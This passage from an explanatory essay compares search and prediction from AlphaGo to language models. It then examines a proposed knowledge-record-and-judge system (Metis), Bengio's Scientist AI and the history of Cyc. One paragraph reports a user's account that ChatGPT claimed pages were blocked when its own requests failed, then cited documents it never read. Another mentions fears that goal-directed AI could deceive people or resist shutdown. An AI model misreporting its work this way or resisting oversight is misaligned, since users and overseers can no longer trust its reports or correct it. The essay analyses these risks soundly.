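The white paper opens with Move 37, which looked like a mistake to experts at first. By the policy network's estimate, only about one strong human player in 10,000 would have chosen it. According to Constantin, the founders credit the move to AlphaGo's search and evaluation, which they consider reasoning and not just prediction. Graepel's essay, as summarised by 机器之心, calls the popular story of a flash of machine intuition the biggest misunderstanding about AlphaGo. A program that simply played the move the policy network rated most likely would have played something else.

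Dean points out that the odds of one in 10,000 come from the network that imitated people, so they measure how unusual the move was for a human, not how good it was. Some other part of the program must have rated the resulting positions highly. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that this must have been the value network, because it had learned from self-play, while the fast playouts also relied on patterns from human games. If so, the search examined a move to which one network gave a low probability, and the value network predicted that it would win.

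Move 37 therefore illustrates the difference between predicting what people play and predicting what wins, and between prediction and search. This complicates the comparison with language models, because developers no longer train them only to imitate people but also reward success in the second stage of training.

Bailey also asks whether the search might never have tried the move. The formula makes this a fair question. If the favourite in the example had a steady value of 0.1 instead of 0, the search would try the outsider only after about 50,000 visits rather than 5,000, and a program short of time would never get that far. Something similar happened two games later, in the fourth game. AlphaGo was ahead until Lee's 78th move, which its networks had not led it to expect, and it then played badly and lost.

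Graepel also values the tree because it records what the program considered. Silver and colleagues print part of such a record from an informal game against Fan Hui, then the European champion. For each candidate move, it gives the policy network's probability, the estimated chance of winning and the share of simulations. It also shows the continuation AlphaGo predicted. Fan Hui played a different reply, but said afterwards that he preferred the predicted one.

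These numbers determined the move, which makes them a more exact record than any language model's chain of thought. But the record doesn't cover what happens inside the networks, so an auditor can see that the value network rated a position at 60% but not why, even if the rating is wrong. After each move, AlphaGo also kept only the part of the tree below the position on the board, so it did not accumulate findings from one game to the next.

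### What search added

To measure how much each part of AlphaGo contributed, Silver and colleagues removed parts and had the resulting versions play one another. They rated the versions on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. The policy network alone reached 1,517, and the search alone, without either network, reached 1,457. AlphaGo with both networks, the playouts and the search reached 2,890 on a single machine. At that rating, it should lose fewer than one game in 2,000 to the policy network alone.

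Graepel says that neither half would have been enough, and these numbers support him. They don't show that search produced the whole gain, though, because the full version also had better evaluations. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,177 without the playouts.

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, linked search and prediction more closely. It learned without any human games, starting from random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how one network both suggested moves and estimated the winner, and a search used it to choose each move as the program played against itself. The search usually found better moves than the network had first suggested, so the researchers trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. The improved network then guided a stronger search, which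 provided better examples for the next round. Google DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as its own teacher. After three days of training, the program beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

After 40 days of training, the final version of AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. Search added more than 2,000 points even though the network had already learned from millions of searches. Without search, the network evaluated the board once and played the move it rated most probable, yet it came within 90 points of the 2015 AlphaGo, which had beaten Fan Hui 5–0 using search on 176 graphics processors. Through training, the network had learned to do in one evaluation much of what the earlier program needed search to do.

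### Strong chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far this can go in chess. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, use search to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a 270-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates from the position and the move alone. To play, the network rates each legal move once, without considering any reply, and the program picks the move with the highest rating.

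It earned a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It had not memorised the answers, because almost every game soon reaches positions that have never occurred before, and only 1.33% of the starting positions in the test puzzles were in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, but the ratings from it aren't comparable with those from games against people or with the Go ratings.

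| Chess program | Search while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |

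AlphaZero applies AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same principles. Both gained hundreds of points from search. The network that learned from Stockfish remained 412 points below Stockfish, which should score about 91% against it. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that a larger network might not be enough to close the gap. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) still named Stockfish 17, which uses search, as the strongest chess program.

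These results make it hard to equate reasoning with search and to treat everything else as mere intuition. Someone who saw only the searchless network's moves would probably conclude that it planned ahead. It may do so in some form, since a network can represent later moves internally without building a tree. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) cites research on lookahead inside an earlier chess network. LeCun's view that real reasoning must involve search therefore needs qualifying, because a network can reach many of the same conclusions as a search without running one.

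Producing the network's training data still required search, though. It took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish running on one processor, and the network never matched Stockfish. AlphaGo Zero kept improving because each new network was used in a search that could find better moves. This suggests a narrower version of Graepel's argument, in which search discovers things and prediction reuses them with less computation. A language model trained on human writing likewise contains the results of much human reasoning. It can be very capable on familiar kinds of problem without the mechanism Graepel wants, but the chess results give no reason to expect it to go far beyond its sources without some process that tests new ideas.

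The case for auditing is less affected. The searchless network is close to AlphaZero in strength, but it gives only a number for each move, so a player who doubts the number has no line of play to examine. AlphaZero also produces a search tree, which the player can use to check the move.

### What Go supplies

AlphaGo could discover new moves because Go provides several things that are missing from open questions, such as whether a new drug slows a disease.

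Go has exact rules, so a program can always compute the position that follows a move. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Eric Jang explained that Chinese and Japanese rules differ slightly, and that Go programs train under a third set designed to be unambiguous. Chemists have no comparable rules for predicting what a new compound will do in the liver.

The list of moves in Go is also short and complete. A board has only 361 points, and the policy network assigns a probability to each legal move. A researcher studying the drug could change the dose, recruit different patients, reread an old trial or question how doctors define the disease. But the best option may be one that nobody has listed, and a search can't reach it however long it runs.

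Every game of Go ends in a definite result that a simple program can determine. The value network learned from the results of 30 million games, so its errors could be measured against a fixed standard. By contrast, it may remain uncertain whether a drug works even after several trials, and the trials may disagree.

Finally, simulation is very fast. One processor thread could play about 1,000 quick games a second from an empty board, so 5,000 playouts would take it about five seconds. A clinical trial can take years, and even a simple laboratory experiment may take days. A search that needs thousands of visits before it tries an unlikely idea is useless if each visit is an experiment.

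In the essay, Graepel accepts that the open world is harder because real situations are only partly known, the possible actions are many and varied, and their consequences may be random or entirely unknown. He proposes a substitute for each part of AlphaGo, replacing progress towards a win with the amount of uncertainty removed.

Some of Go's advantages have turned out to be unnecessary. MuZero, a successor that DeepMind published in 2020, learned to plan in Atari video games without being given their rules. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for Stratego, a board wargame in which players can't see which pieces their opponent has where. The program cost a few thousand dollars and far surpassed the best human players, whom earlier projects had failed to match after spending millions.

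But both programs could play as many games as they needed and learn from a definite score. The same is largely true of the practical successes Dean lists. Versions of AlphaGo's method brought gains of 5% to 30% in tasks such as laying out computer chips, multiplying matrices and sorting data, and AlphaProof applied it to olympiad mathematics. In each case a computer can test a candidate solution quickly. None of them shows that the method works when the only way to test a solution is a slow and unreliable experiment.

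### Tree search for language models

Researchers have tried to give language models the same kind of search. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes the best-known failure. The team had its model break answers into smaller parts so that a tree search inspired by AlphaGo, guided by a value model, could explore different ways to continue. The team hoped to train both models again on the answers the search found, as AlphaGo Zero had done with its network.

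The first obstacle was the number of possible continuations. A language model typically chooses among about 100,000 tokens at each step, so a 1,000-token answer has roughly 10^5,000 possible forms, compared with 10^360 possible games of Go. The team limited how far the search could extend each branch, but then the model could get stuck on an answer that was better than similar answers but still not good. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, lists this as one of the reasons for abandoning the search.

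The value model caused the other problem. It has to estimate whether a partial solution is on the right track, and the DeepSeek team found it hard to train one that could do so in enough detail. Without reliable estimates, extra search doesn't produce better examples, and the cycle of improvement never starts. The team acknowledged that search with a ready-made value model can improve a model's answers, but they couldn't reproduce the self-improvement that had made AlphaGo Zero so strong.

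DeepSeek instead had the model write complete solutions and rewarded those whose final answers were correct. Other developers have used similar methods, including Microsoft AI (2026), which reports teaching a model to reason by reinforcement learning alone, in runs of thousands of steps, without first giving it examples of written reasoning to copy. These methods keep the trial and error that improved the copy of AlphaGo's policy network but leave out its search tree. The model can still abandon one approach in its chain of thought and try another, but no separate program keeps count of the alternatives or compares their values.

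Later work has found ways around the first obstacle. *DeepSearch* (2025) puts tree search back into training, for problems whose answers software can check. Each branch is a passage of 256 tokens rather than a single token, so a solution limited to 16,384 tokens is at most 64 steps deep, shorter than a typical game of Go. When the researchers made the passages longer, the tree had fewer branches and the search was less likely to find a correct solution.

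*MARVEL* (2026) comes closer to what Metis describes. It is a research assistant that looks up documents to answer technical questions, and its tree consists of smaller questions rather than pieces of text. In an ordinary lookup, if the first query misses an important document, every later step lacks it too. *MARVEL* therefore explores several lines of questioning, spends more computing time on those that look most promising, and writes an answer using the best evidence from all of them.

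So a language model can take part in a search even if it doesn't run one internally, and researchers can keep the tree small by choosing larger steps. Judging those steps is still the difficult part. *DeepSearch* can rely on checkable answers, as AlphaGo relied on the results of 30 million finished games. A program that investigates an open question has to decide which line of inquiry looks promising without a comparable set of past investigations with clear outcomes to learn from.

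## The proposed design: a knowledge record, a judge and a next question

Metis proposes to use uncertainty in place of the score that AlphaGo used, because an investigation has no score. A program can list possible explanations, give each a probability and calculate how much a question is likely to narrow the list. It can then compare very different questions, such as what a blood test would show and what old patient files contain, though the comparison depends on how good the list and the probabilities are.

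### The loop

The design starts with a knowledge record, an explicit store of claims, certainties and evidence. In Graepel's essay, as 机器之心 summarises it, the record shows what the system has confirmed, what it doubts, what it has ruled out and which questions are still open. Reasoning is a series of moves that change the record. A move can draw a conclusion, break a problem into smaller ones, or decide what to ask, calculate or test next. Graepel considers that last decision the most important.

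In this plan, language models suggest ways to attack a problem, operate other software and help assess whether the evidence supports a claim. The separate judge admits claims and scores each move by how much uncertainty it removed. The system would learn from earlier investigations how to choose better moves. Graepel calls this, roughly, the scientific method on steroids. He told Butcher that without the scientific method, people have no reliable way to produce new knowledge.

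Graepel has described these parts, but the following example of how they might fit together is a reconstruction. Suppose a factory's water pump has stopped. The system records the stoppage, and a language model suggests four causes, each with a probability. The system compares the available tests and picks the one likely to remove the most uncertainty. A technician supplies the result, the system revises the probabilities, and the judge decides whether any cause is now certain enough to accept. If so, the system stores that cause with the test results. Otherwise, it picks another test.

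In 机器之心's account, Graepel does not specify what an entry looks like, how the system computes its certainty or what the judge is. The judge could be a statistical program, a second language model or a person. The choice matters because a statistical program can combine probabilities exactly but can't read a medical paper, while a language model can read the paper but may misunderstand it.

### Hintikka's game of questions

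According to Constantin, the white paper models the process on an idea from the Finnish philosopher and logician Jaakko Hintikka. He described inquiry as a game in which an inquirer puts questions to a source of answers, such as an experiment, a witness, a database or the inquirer's own memory. He collected much of his work on this idea in *Socratic Epistemology* (2007).

The inquirer can draw a conclusion from what is already known, or ask a question and add the answer to the premises. Hintikka liked to illustrate this with the Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears from its stable at night. The questions are whether there was a watchdog (yes), whether it barked (no), and whom a watchdog doesn't bark at (someone it knows well). The answers point to the horse's trainer. Anyone can draw that conclusion once the answers are in place, so Holmes's skill was in thinking to ask about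 the dog.

Hintikka therefore distinguished the rules that define a game from the rules for playing it well. Someone who knows only how the chess pieces move can play legally and still lose every game. Similarly, a reasoner can make no logical mistakes and still make no progress because its questions are useless. Graepel's list of moves also includes deductions and questions, and he follows Hintikka's emphasis on strategy by stressing the choice of the next question.

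Hintikka also requires the inquirer to establish what a question takes for granted before asking it. "Who took the horse?" assumes that somebody took it. "Which of these four parts has failed?" assumes that one of the four has, and a system that never checks this assumption can reach a false answer even if every other step of its investigation is correct.

In the simplest version of the game, every answer is true. Hintikka knew that real sources make mistakes, so he allowed the inquirer to "bracket" a doubtful answer, or set it aside for now. But most evidence in medicine or engineering is neither fully trustworthy nor worthless, and a system needs numbers to weigh it.

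### What a question is worth

Bayesian updating is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. Graepel's TrueSkill used it to revise players' ratings, so it is a reasonable guess at what Metis would use. The rule is:

new probability of a cause = old probability × probability of the result if that cause is the true one ÷ overall probability of the result

A cause gains probability if it made the result more likely than the other causes did on average, and loses probability if it made the result less likely than they did.

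To compare questions, the system also needs a measure of its total uncertainty. The usual one is Claude Shannon's entropy, measured in bits. For causes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = p₁ × log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ × log₂(1/p₂) + …

A fair coin toss has an uncertainty H of 1 bit. Four equally likely causes have 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits, which matches the two yes-or-no questions needed to tell them apart. If one cause is certain, H is zero.

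Nobody knows the answer to a question before asking it, so the system has to average over the possible answers:

expected information gain = H now − average H after the answer

The average weights each possible answer by its probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed valuing experiments this way in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956).

Suppose the pump's fuse has blown, its switch has broken, its blades have jammed or its motor has burnt out, and all four are equally likely, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. A technician can measure whether electricity reaches the motor. If it doesn't, the cause is the fuse or the switch, and if it does, the cause is the blades or the motor. An error-free reading always leaves two equally likely causes, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the technician gains 1 bit of information.

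The technician can instead inspect the fuse. There is a one in four chance that it has blown, which would leave 0 bits of uncertainty. Otherwise three equally likely causes remain, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the inspection gains 0.81 bits. The voltage reading is the better test because it divides the causes more evenly.

The ranking can change when a test can give wrong results. The last two rows of this table assume that the test is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the true cause.

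| Test | Error rate | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage reading (two causes against two) | 0% | 1.00 bit |
| Fuse inspection (one cause against three) | 0% | 0.81 bits |
| Voltage reading | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Fuse inspection | 10% | 0.41 bits |

A voltage reading with a 10% error rate gives just over half as much information as a perfect one, and less than an error-free look at the fuse. The reading and the fuse check are equally informative when the reading is wrong about 3% of the time. A system that chose questions only by how evenly they divided the possibilities would miss this difference, so it also needs measured error rates for its instruments.

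Expected information gain doesn't account for the time or money a test takes either. If the voltage reading takes a minute and opening the fuse box takes an hour, a sensible technician takes the reading first, even though it is less informative. A system can allow for this by dividing the gain by the time or money the test takes.

Accounting for the stakes is harder. A patient might have one of two harmless viruses, with a probability of 49.5% each, or meningitis, with a probability of 1%. A perfect test for the first virus gains almost exactly 1 bit, while a perfect test for meningitis gains 0.08 bits. By this measure the system should test for the virus first, but any doctor would start by ruling out meningitis. Choosing the step that removes the most uncertainty works well when all mistakes are about equally serious, which they are not in medicine, the first field on Graepel's list. Metis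 would have to weigh the answers by their consequences, so the system would need values as well as facts.

### When the judge should refuse

Suppose the technician takes the quick voltage reading, with its 10% error rate, and it shows no power at the motor. This result has a probability of 0.9 if the fuse or the switch has failed and 0.1 if the fault is in the blades or the motor. Multiplying by the old probability of 0.25 gives 0.225 each for the fuse and the switch, and 0.025 each for the blades and the motor. Dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives new probabilities of 0.45 each for the fuse and the switch, and 0.05 each for the blades and the motor.

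The system can be 90% sure that the fault is in the fuse or the switch, but it can't tell which. If the judge requires a probability of 0.95 before accepting a claim, it has to refuse. Repeating the measurement can't help, because both causes predict the same reading. Even after a hundred readings of "no power", neither cause's probability could rise above 0.5.

The expected information gain reflects this without any special rule. A second voltage reading would now yield an expected 0.21 bits and an error-free look at the fuse 0.99, so the next step should be to open the fuse box. Suppose the fuse is intact. The technician can't test the sealed switch directly, so they take another voltage reading, which again shows no power.

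| Evidence so far | Fuse | Switch | Blades | Motor | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 bits |
| No power at the motor | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.47 bits |
| Fuse intact | 0 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.87 bits |
| No power, second reading | 0 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 bits |

The judge can now accept that the switch has broken. The repeated reading is conclusive only because the fuse has already been ruled out. A system that had permanently marked that reading as useless would have missed the answer, so the system has to recalculate the value of every question after each result.

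The example also shows a problem with the judge as 机器之心 describes it, which scores a move by the uncertainty it removed. Suppose the technician had repeated the voltage reading before looking at the fuse, and this time found power. The two readings would cancel out, all four causes would return to a probability of 0.25, and the uncertainty would rise from 1.47 bits to 2. Scored by its actual effect, the second reading would get minus 0.53 bits, even though it usefully stopped the system from trusting the first.

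Science depends on results of this kind. If Metis trained its system to prefer moves that actually reduced uncertainty, the system could learn to avoid tests that might prove it wrong. Scoring moves by their expected reduction in uncertainty avoids this, because that expected reduction can never be negative if the system's probabilities are right. Graepel may well mean the expected reduction, since Constantin describes a system that chooses each step by how much it cuts uncertainty, and the system can only estimate that before taking the step.

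### Where the loop can fail

Butcher quotes Graepel as saying of the system, "It knows what it knows. It knows what it doesn't know." The second claim can be true of a question somebody has entered as open, but not of a cause nobody has thought of.

Suppose a corroded cable between the switch and the motor has stopped the pump. That cable would produce all three results in the table: no power, an intact fuse, and no power again. The judge would then accept a false claim with 98% certainty, and an auditor who checked every entry would find no error, because the results and the arithmetic are all correct. The factory would discover the mistake only when it replaced the switch and the pump still didn't start.

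One remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else". If the system sets aside 5% at the start, it must also estimate how likely each result would be under a cause it can't name. It might guess 50% for "no power" and 100% for an intact fuse. After the same three results, the switch's probability is then 0.92, so the judge doesn't accept it and the system keeps looking. But a third reading of "no power" raises the probability to 0.96, and the judge accepts the switch. The reserve has only delayed the error, because the guess of 50% was too low for a corroded cable. Adding a fifth entry to the list would help, but producing one takes imagination more than calculation. Metis plans to use the language model for that.

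Errors can also arise as evidence is added to the record. Tow (2026), in *An Epistemic Failure*, gives an example from his own website, an archive of essays and research. He asked ChatGPT to examine 187 documents there and suggest questions that visitors might ask about them. By his account, the program failed to load some pages and reported that they were unreachable, though he could open them himself. It attributed the problem to causes such as blocked crawlers or server restrictions, then gave footnoted advice about documents it had never opened.

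This is one user's complaint about one session, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show what a knowledge record would have to guard against. The program observed that a request failed but reported that the site was blocking visitors. If a system stored that report as a finding with the page's address, a judge that saw only the entry would find a definite claim with a real source. Tow remarks that a citation shows at most that a source exists, not that anything read it.

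A careful design would store the observation separately from the interpretation. The entry would read "the request failed at 5.40 this morning", and the explanation would be weighed against others, including a fault in the system's own software. The judge would also need to go back to the original document from time to time. If it relies on the same language model that misread the document, it is likely to misread it again, and its check adds little unless its mistakes are independent of the reader's.

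Sources can share mistakes too. Suppose three reports each have an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question that starts out even, and all three agree. If they are independent, each multiplies the odds by four, giving 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.98. If two of them copied the first, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 0.8. A judge with a threshold of 0.95 should accept the claim in the first case and refuse it in the second. Similarly, if the meter used on the pump has a broken lead, it will show no power every time, so a second voltage reading should leave the switch's probability at 0.82. The system must therefore record where each source got its information, which medical reviews, news reports and websites often don't make clear.

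A conclusion can be unreliable even when each claim behind it is well supported. If the judge accepts claims at a certainty of 0.95 and the system later treats them as settled, a conclusion that needs ten independent claims has a probability of only about 0.6 that all ten are true. With fourteen claims, the probability falls below one half. Philosophers have argued about a version of this problem since Henry Kyburg described the lottery paradox in 1961. It seems reasonable to believe of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose, but not that they all will. The practical solution is to keep track of the probabilities instead of rounding them up to certainty. This limits how much work the system saves by reusing "verified" knowledge, because it must account for the remaining uncertainty each time.

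### The cost of comparing questions

A person can do these sums by hand for four causes and two tests. But 30 claims, each either true or false, have 2³⁰ possible combinations, or about a billion. If the claims affect one another, as facts about a disease usually do, an exact calculation may have to consider every combination for each possible answer to each possible question.

Programs can save computation by looking only one question ahead, but they sometimes miss the value of questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose a machine fails when exactly one of its two valves is open, and each valve is equally likely to be open or closed. Checking one valve leaves the chance of failure at one half, while checking both settles whether the machine will fail. A system that scored questions one at a time would therefore score either check as useless. Planning further ahead solves this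 problem, but the computation grows quickly, since 20 available tests allow 3.2 million different sequences of five.

The usual compromise is to work with a sample of the hypotheses and a shortlist of questions. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) used language models to supply both in *BED-LLM* (Bayesian experimental design with large language models). They tested the method on twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. If each question halves the remaining possibilities, twenty questions can in principle distinguish about a million (2²⁰).

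In *BED-LLM*, a language model first suggests what the hidden thing might be, given the answers so far. The program checks these suggestions against the earlier answers and discards those that don't fit, because the model may still suggest a dog after the answer "it isn't a mammal". The model also proposes several questions and estimates how likely each answer would be for each remaining suggestion. The program uses these estimates to calculate each question's expected information gain, and asks the question with the highest value.

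The researchers found that this procedure identified the answer substantially more often than letting the same model choose its own questions. It also did better at working out a user's preferences, where the answers are less clear-cut. The model's weights did not change, so the gain came from the procedure around it. This is good evidence for one part of Metis's design, and it confirms what Duvenaud suspected in his exchange with Graepel, that the right tools can improve an ordinary language model's reasoning.

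Twenty questions is an easy setting, though, because the other player knows the answer and replies at once, and the game reveals whether the final guess was right. The procedure also takes both its hypotheses and its probabilities from the language model, so it can choose a question that separates the listed hypotheses well even when the list is poor. A laboratory would have to replace the model's estimate of an experiment's reliability with a measured error rate.

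### Inspecting and editing the record

Graepel told Butcher that mixing everything in the weights is the transformer's "original sin", and that separating knowledge from reasoning makes AI much safer. The core of the argument is sound. In the online debate over his essay, which 机器之心 also covers, a reader called KingBroken pointed out that pen and paper don't create the ability to reason, but that what people write down gives others something to inspect. A knowledge record would likewise let people inspect what a machine has written down.

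A chain of thought is also written down, however, and can still be unfaithful, so the difference has to lie in how the system uses the text. If the judge and the question-chooser compute their decisions from the record, as in the pump example, then the entries determine the outcome. If a language model reaches a conclusion first and fills in the record afterwards, the record can be as unfaithful as a chain of thought. Once Metis releases its system, outside testers could check which is happening by deleting or reversing the evidence for a claim and seeing whether the system changes its conclusion and its next question.

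Editing raises a similar issue. Withdrawing an outdated treatment guideline is easy if it is a single entry, but the system may already have drawn other conclusions from it. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), Jon Doyle described a program that stored the reasons for each of its beliefs, so it could withdraw a belief when those reasons no longer held. This approach has an advantage over editing a neural network's weights, which often leaves related facts unchanged, but it requires the system to store every dependency, including those that a neural network supplied without stating them.

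An editable record is also easier to corrupt than a model's weights. Changing weights takes technical skill and may visibly damage the model, but an attacker could forge an entry in plain language that misleads every later investigation relying on it. Access control therefore has to prevent unauthorised edits as well as unauthorised reading. It also protects only what is in the record, so a company could stop most users from reading its entries on dangerous viruses, but the language model might still give them the same facts if it learned them in training.

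For similar reasons, an inspector who finds that every entry in a record is correct can't conclude that the record is complete. Nothing in it would show that the missing cable had been left out. The entries also don't show what the system will do with them. For example, an accurate description of a bank's security weaknesses is as useful to a burglar as it is to the bank.

The rule for choosing questions can select harmful experiments. The quickest way to find out whether a valve is essential may be to close it, and the most informative medical trial might withhold a treatment that patients need. People forbid such experiments because they care about more than information. Metis could write prohibitions into the record, where they would be easier to check than tendencies spread across billions of weights. Somebody would still have to write the right prohibitions, and the neural networks would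 have to recognise when one applied.

### Scientist AI

The closest published proposal is Scientist AI, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it. The system has a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of their uncertainty. Like Metis, Bengio and colleagues want to separate what a system knows from how it reasons, and to have it behave more like a scientist than a fluent speaker.

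Metis's judge accepts or refuses a claim, whereas Scientist AI would keep competing theories and average their predictions, giving more weight to theories that explain the data better. If asked after the first voltage reading whether a new fuse would restart the pump, it would answer "45%" without having to decide which part had failed. This avoids the build-up of small doubts that comes from treating accepted claims as settled. But anyone auditing the answer has to examine many theories and their weights instead of one claim and its evidence. The average can also be badly wrong if all the theories leave out the corroded cable.

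The deeper disagreement is about action. Bengio and colleagues worry that a capable system with its own goals could deceive people or resist being switched off, so they want Scientist AI to have no goals and only to explain and predict. They propose using it, among other things, as a guardrail for other AI systems, where safety comes from keeping the system that judges actions separate from the one that pursues goals. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and if the probability was too high, the action would not go ahead.

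Metis also has a separate judge, but it decides whether claims are true, not whether actions are safe. The rest of the system is meant to choose its own next steps, run experiments and eventually control robots. A harmful experiment can produce excellent evidence, so the judge could accept the resulting claim without flagging the experiment. To get the protection that Bengio and colleagues intend, Metis would need a second check on the safety of each step before the system takes it.

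## Cyc: four decades of writing knowledge down

The idea of storing a machine's knowledge in an explicit record is much older than Metis. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the largest attempt, Cyc (pronounced "sike", from "encyclopedia"), in 1984. Cyc eventually provided the kind of audit trail Graepel wants, but it never achieved the general intelligence Lenat predicted.

Lenat's earlier programs made discoveries by following rules of thumb, but soon stopped finding anything new. He concluded that a machine first needs a broad stock of common sense. According to a summary reprinted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), he planned to have people write millions of facts and rules by hand. These would prime a "knowledge pump", and the system would then learn by itself from reading and experiments.

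Much of this knowledge is so obvious that hardly anyone writes it down. Lenat (1995) notes, for example, that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table.

### From an assertion to an argument

Cyc stores its assertions in a logical language called CycL. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain how it works. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of relying on language models alone. In ordinary logical notation, their version of "people love their children" is:

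(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

This means that for every x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y. Suppose somebody sees their daughter take her first step, and a user asks whether that person is smiling. With a few more rules, a program can reason as follows:

1. A daughter is one of her parent's children, and people love their children, so this person loves the daughter.
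2. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and the person saw it happen.
3. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so this person is happy.
4. Happy people smile, so this person is smiling.

Cyc can show every step of such an argument and the source of each fact and rule. Unlike the steps in a chain of thought, these steps produced the answer.

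Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument, not a proof, because some parents don't love their children. Nearly all of Cyc's rules hold only by default, so it often finds arguments on both sides and needs further rules to choose between them. In one of their examples, Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. They assume that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but that most people in Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc prefers the more specific argument and concludes that Fred speaks Basque. The premise about Vitoria is false, because most people there speak Spanish. An auditor could find that premise in the trace but couldn't tell from the trace that it was false.

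Each assertion also belongs to a context in which it holds. Cyc can name some Jedi in its *Star Wars* context and answer that there are none in its real-world context. Assertions in a context for 2023 don't each have to mention the year, which saves work. Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts. Metis's record would need something similar, since a dose that is right for adults may be wrong for children.

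### Why Cyc did not become general AI

According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc held tens of millions of assertions by 2023 and had taken 2,000 person-years of work. Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, counts 30 million rules and puts the cost at $200 million. Together, these figures work out to about $7 and eight minutes of work per rule.

The team needed fewer statements partly because it looked for general rules. Cyc might have needed about 100 million separate statements to distinguish every pair among 10,000 kinds of living thing, such as a moose and a mouse. The team instead gave it the standard biological classification and one rule, under which two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

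Finding such rules took skill. Cyc's staff read ordinary sentences and asked what the writer had taken for granted. When a sentence says that a horse entered a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that the head is the horse's because barns don't have heads. A staff member would record that animals have heads, normally one each, and that no two animals share one. Larger teams generally got less done in total because their work became less coherent.

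In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice as much of both. The project took about as much labour as his higher estimate but more than fifty times as many rules, and Cyc still couldn't learn mostly by itself.

Speed was another obstacle. CycL can express almost anything people say, including what one person believes about another's plans, but the more a logical language can express, the slower it is to reason in. Lenat reports that Cyc's general theorem prover, used as a last resort, timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off in about 2013. Cyc relies instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One stores chains of locations in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way in a single step.

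When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts how they did it faster, and often wrote another reasoner based on their answers. People therefore had to supply methods of reasoning as well as facts. Having several reasoners also complicates Graepel's hope of keeping knowledge and reasoning apart. Cyc separates them in principle, but it stores some knowledge in several forms to suit different reasoners, so a correction has to be made in every copy.

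Cyc found practical uses. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that sought its help. In a project with the clinic, Cyc searched for biological explanations of statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases. One explanation connected a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. An intermediate step predicted slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patients' records. This is close to what Metis proposes for science, because an explicit argument can suggest what to measure next.

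MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc identified a possible case of insider dealing. Cyc inferred that two people knew each other from an organisational chart showing that they had once sat next to each other.

These examples show that Cyc could be useful, but not how often it was right. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc may have had little influence on other researchers because it was a closed system. Liu also blames the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, and finds no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence. A magazine profile, *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), appeared the week after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had called Cyc "the most notorious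 failure in the history of AI". That is harsh on a system with paying customers, but Cycorp published too little for outsiders to defend Cyc.

### Two lessons from the same history

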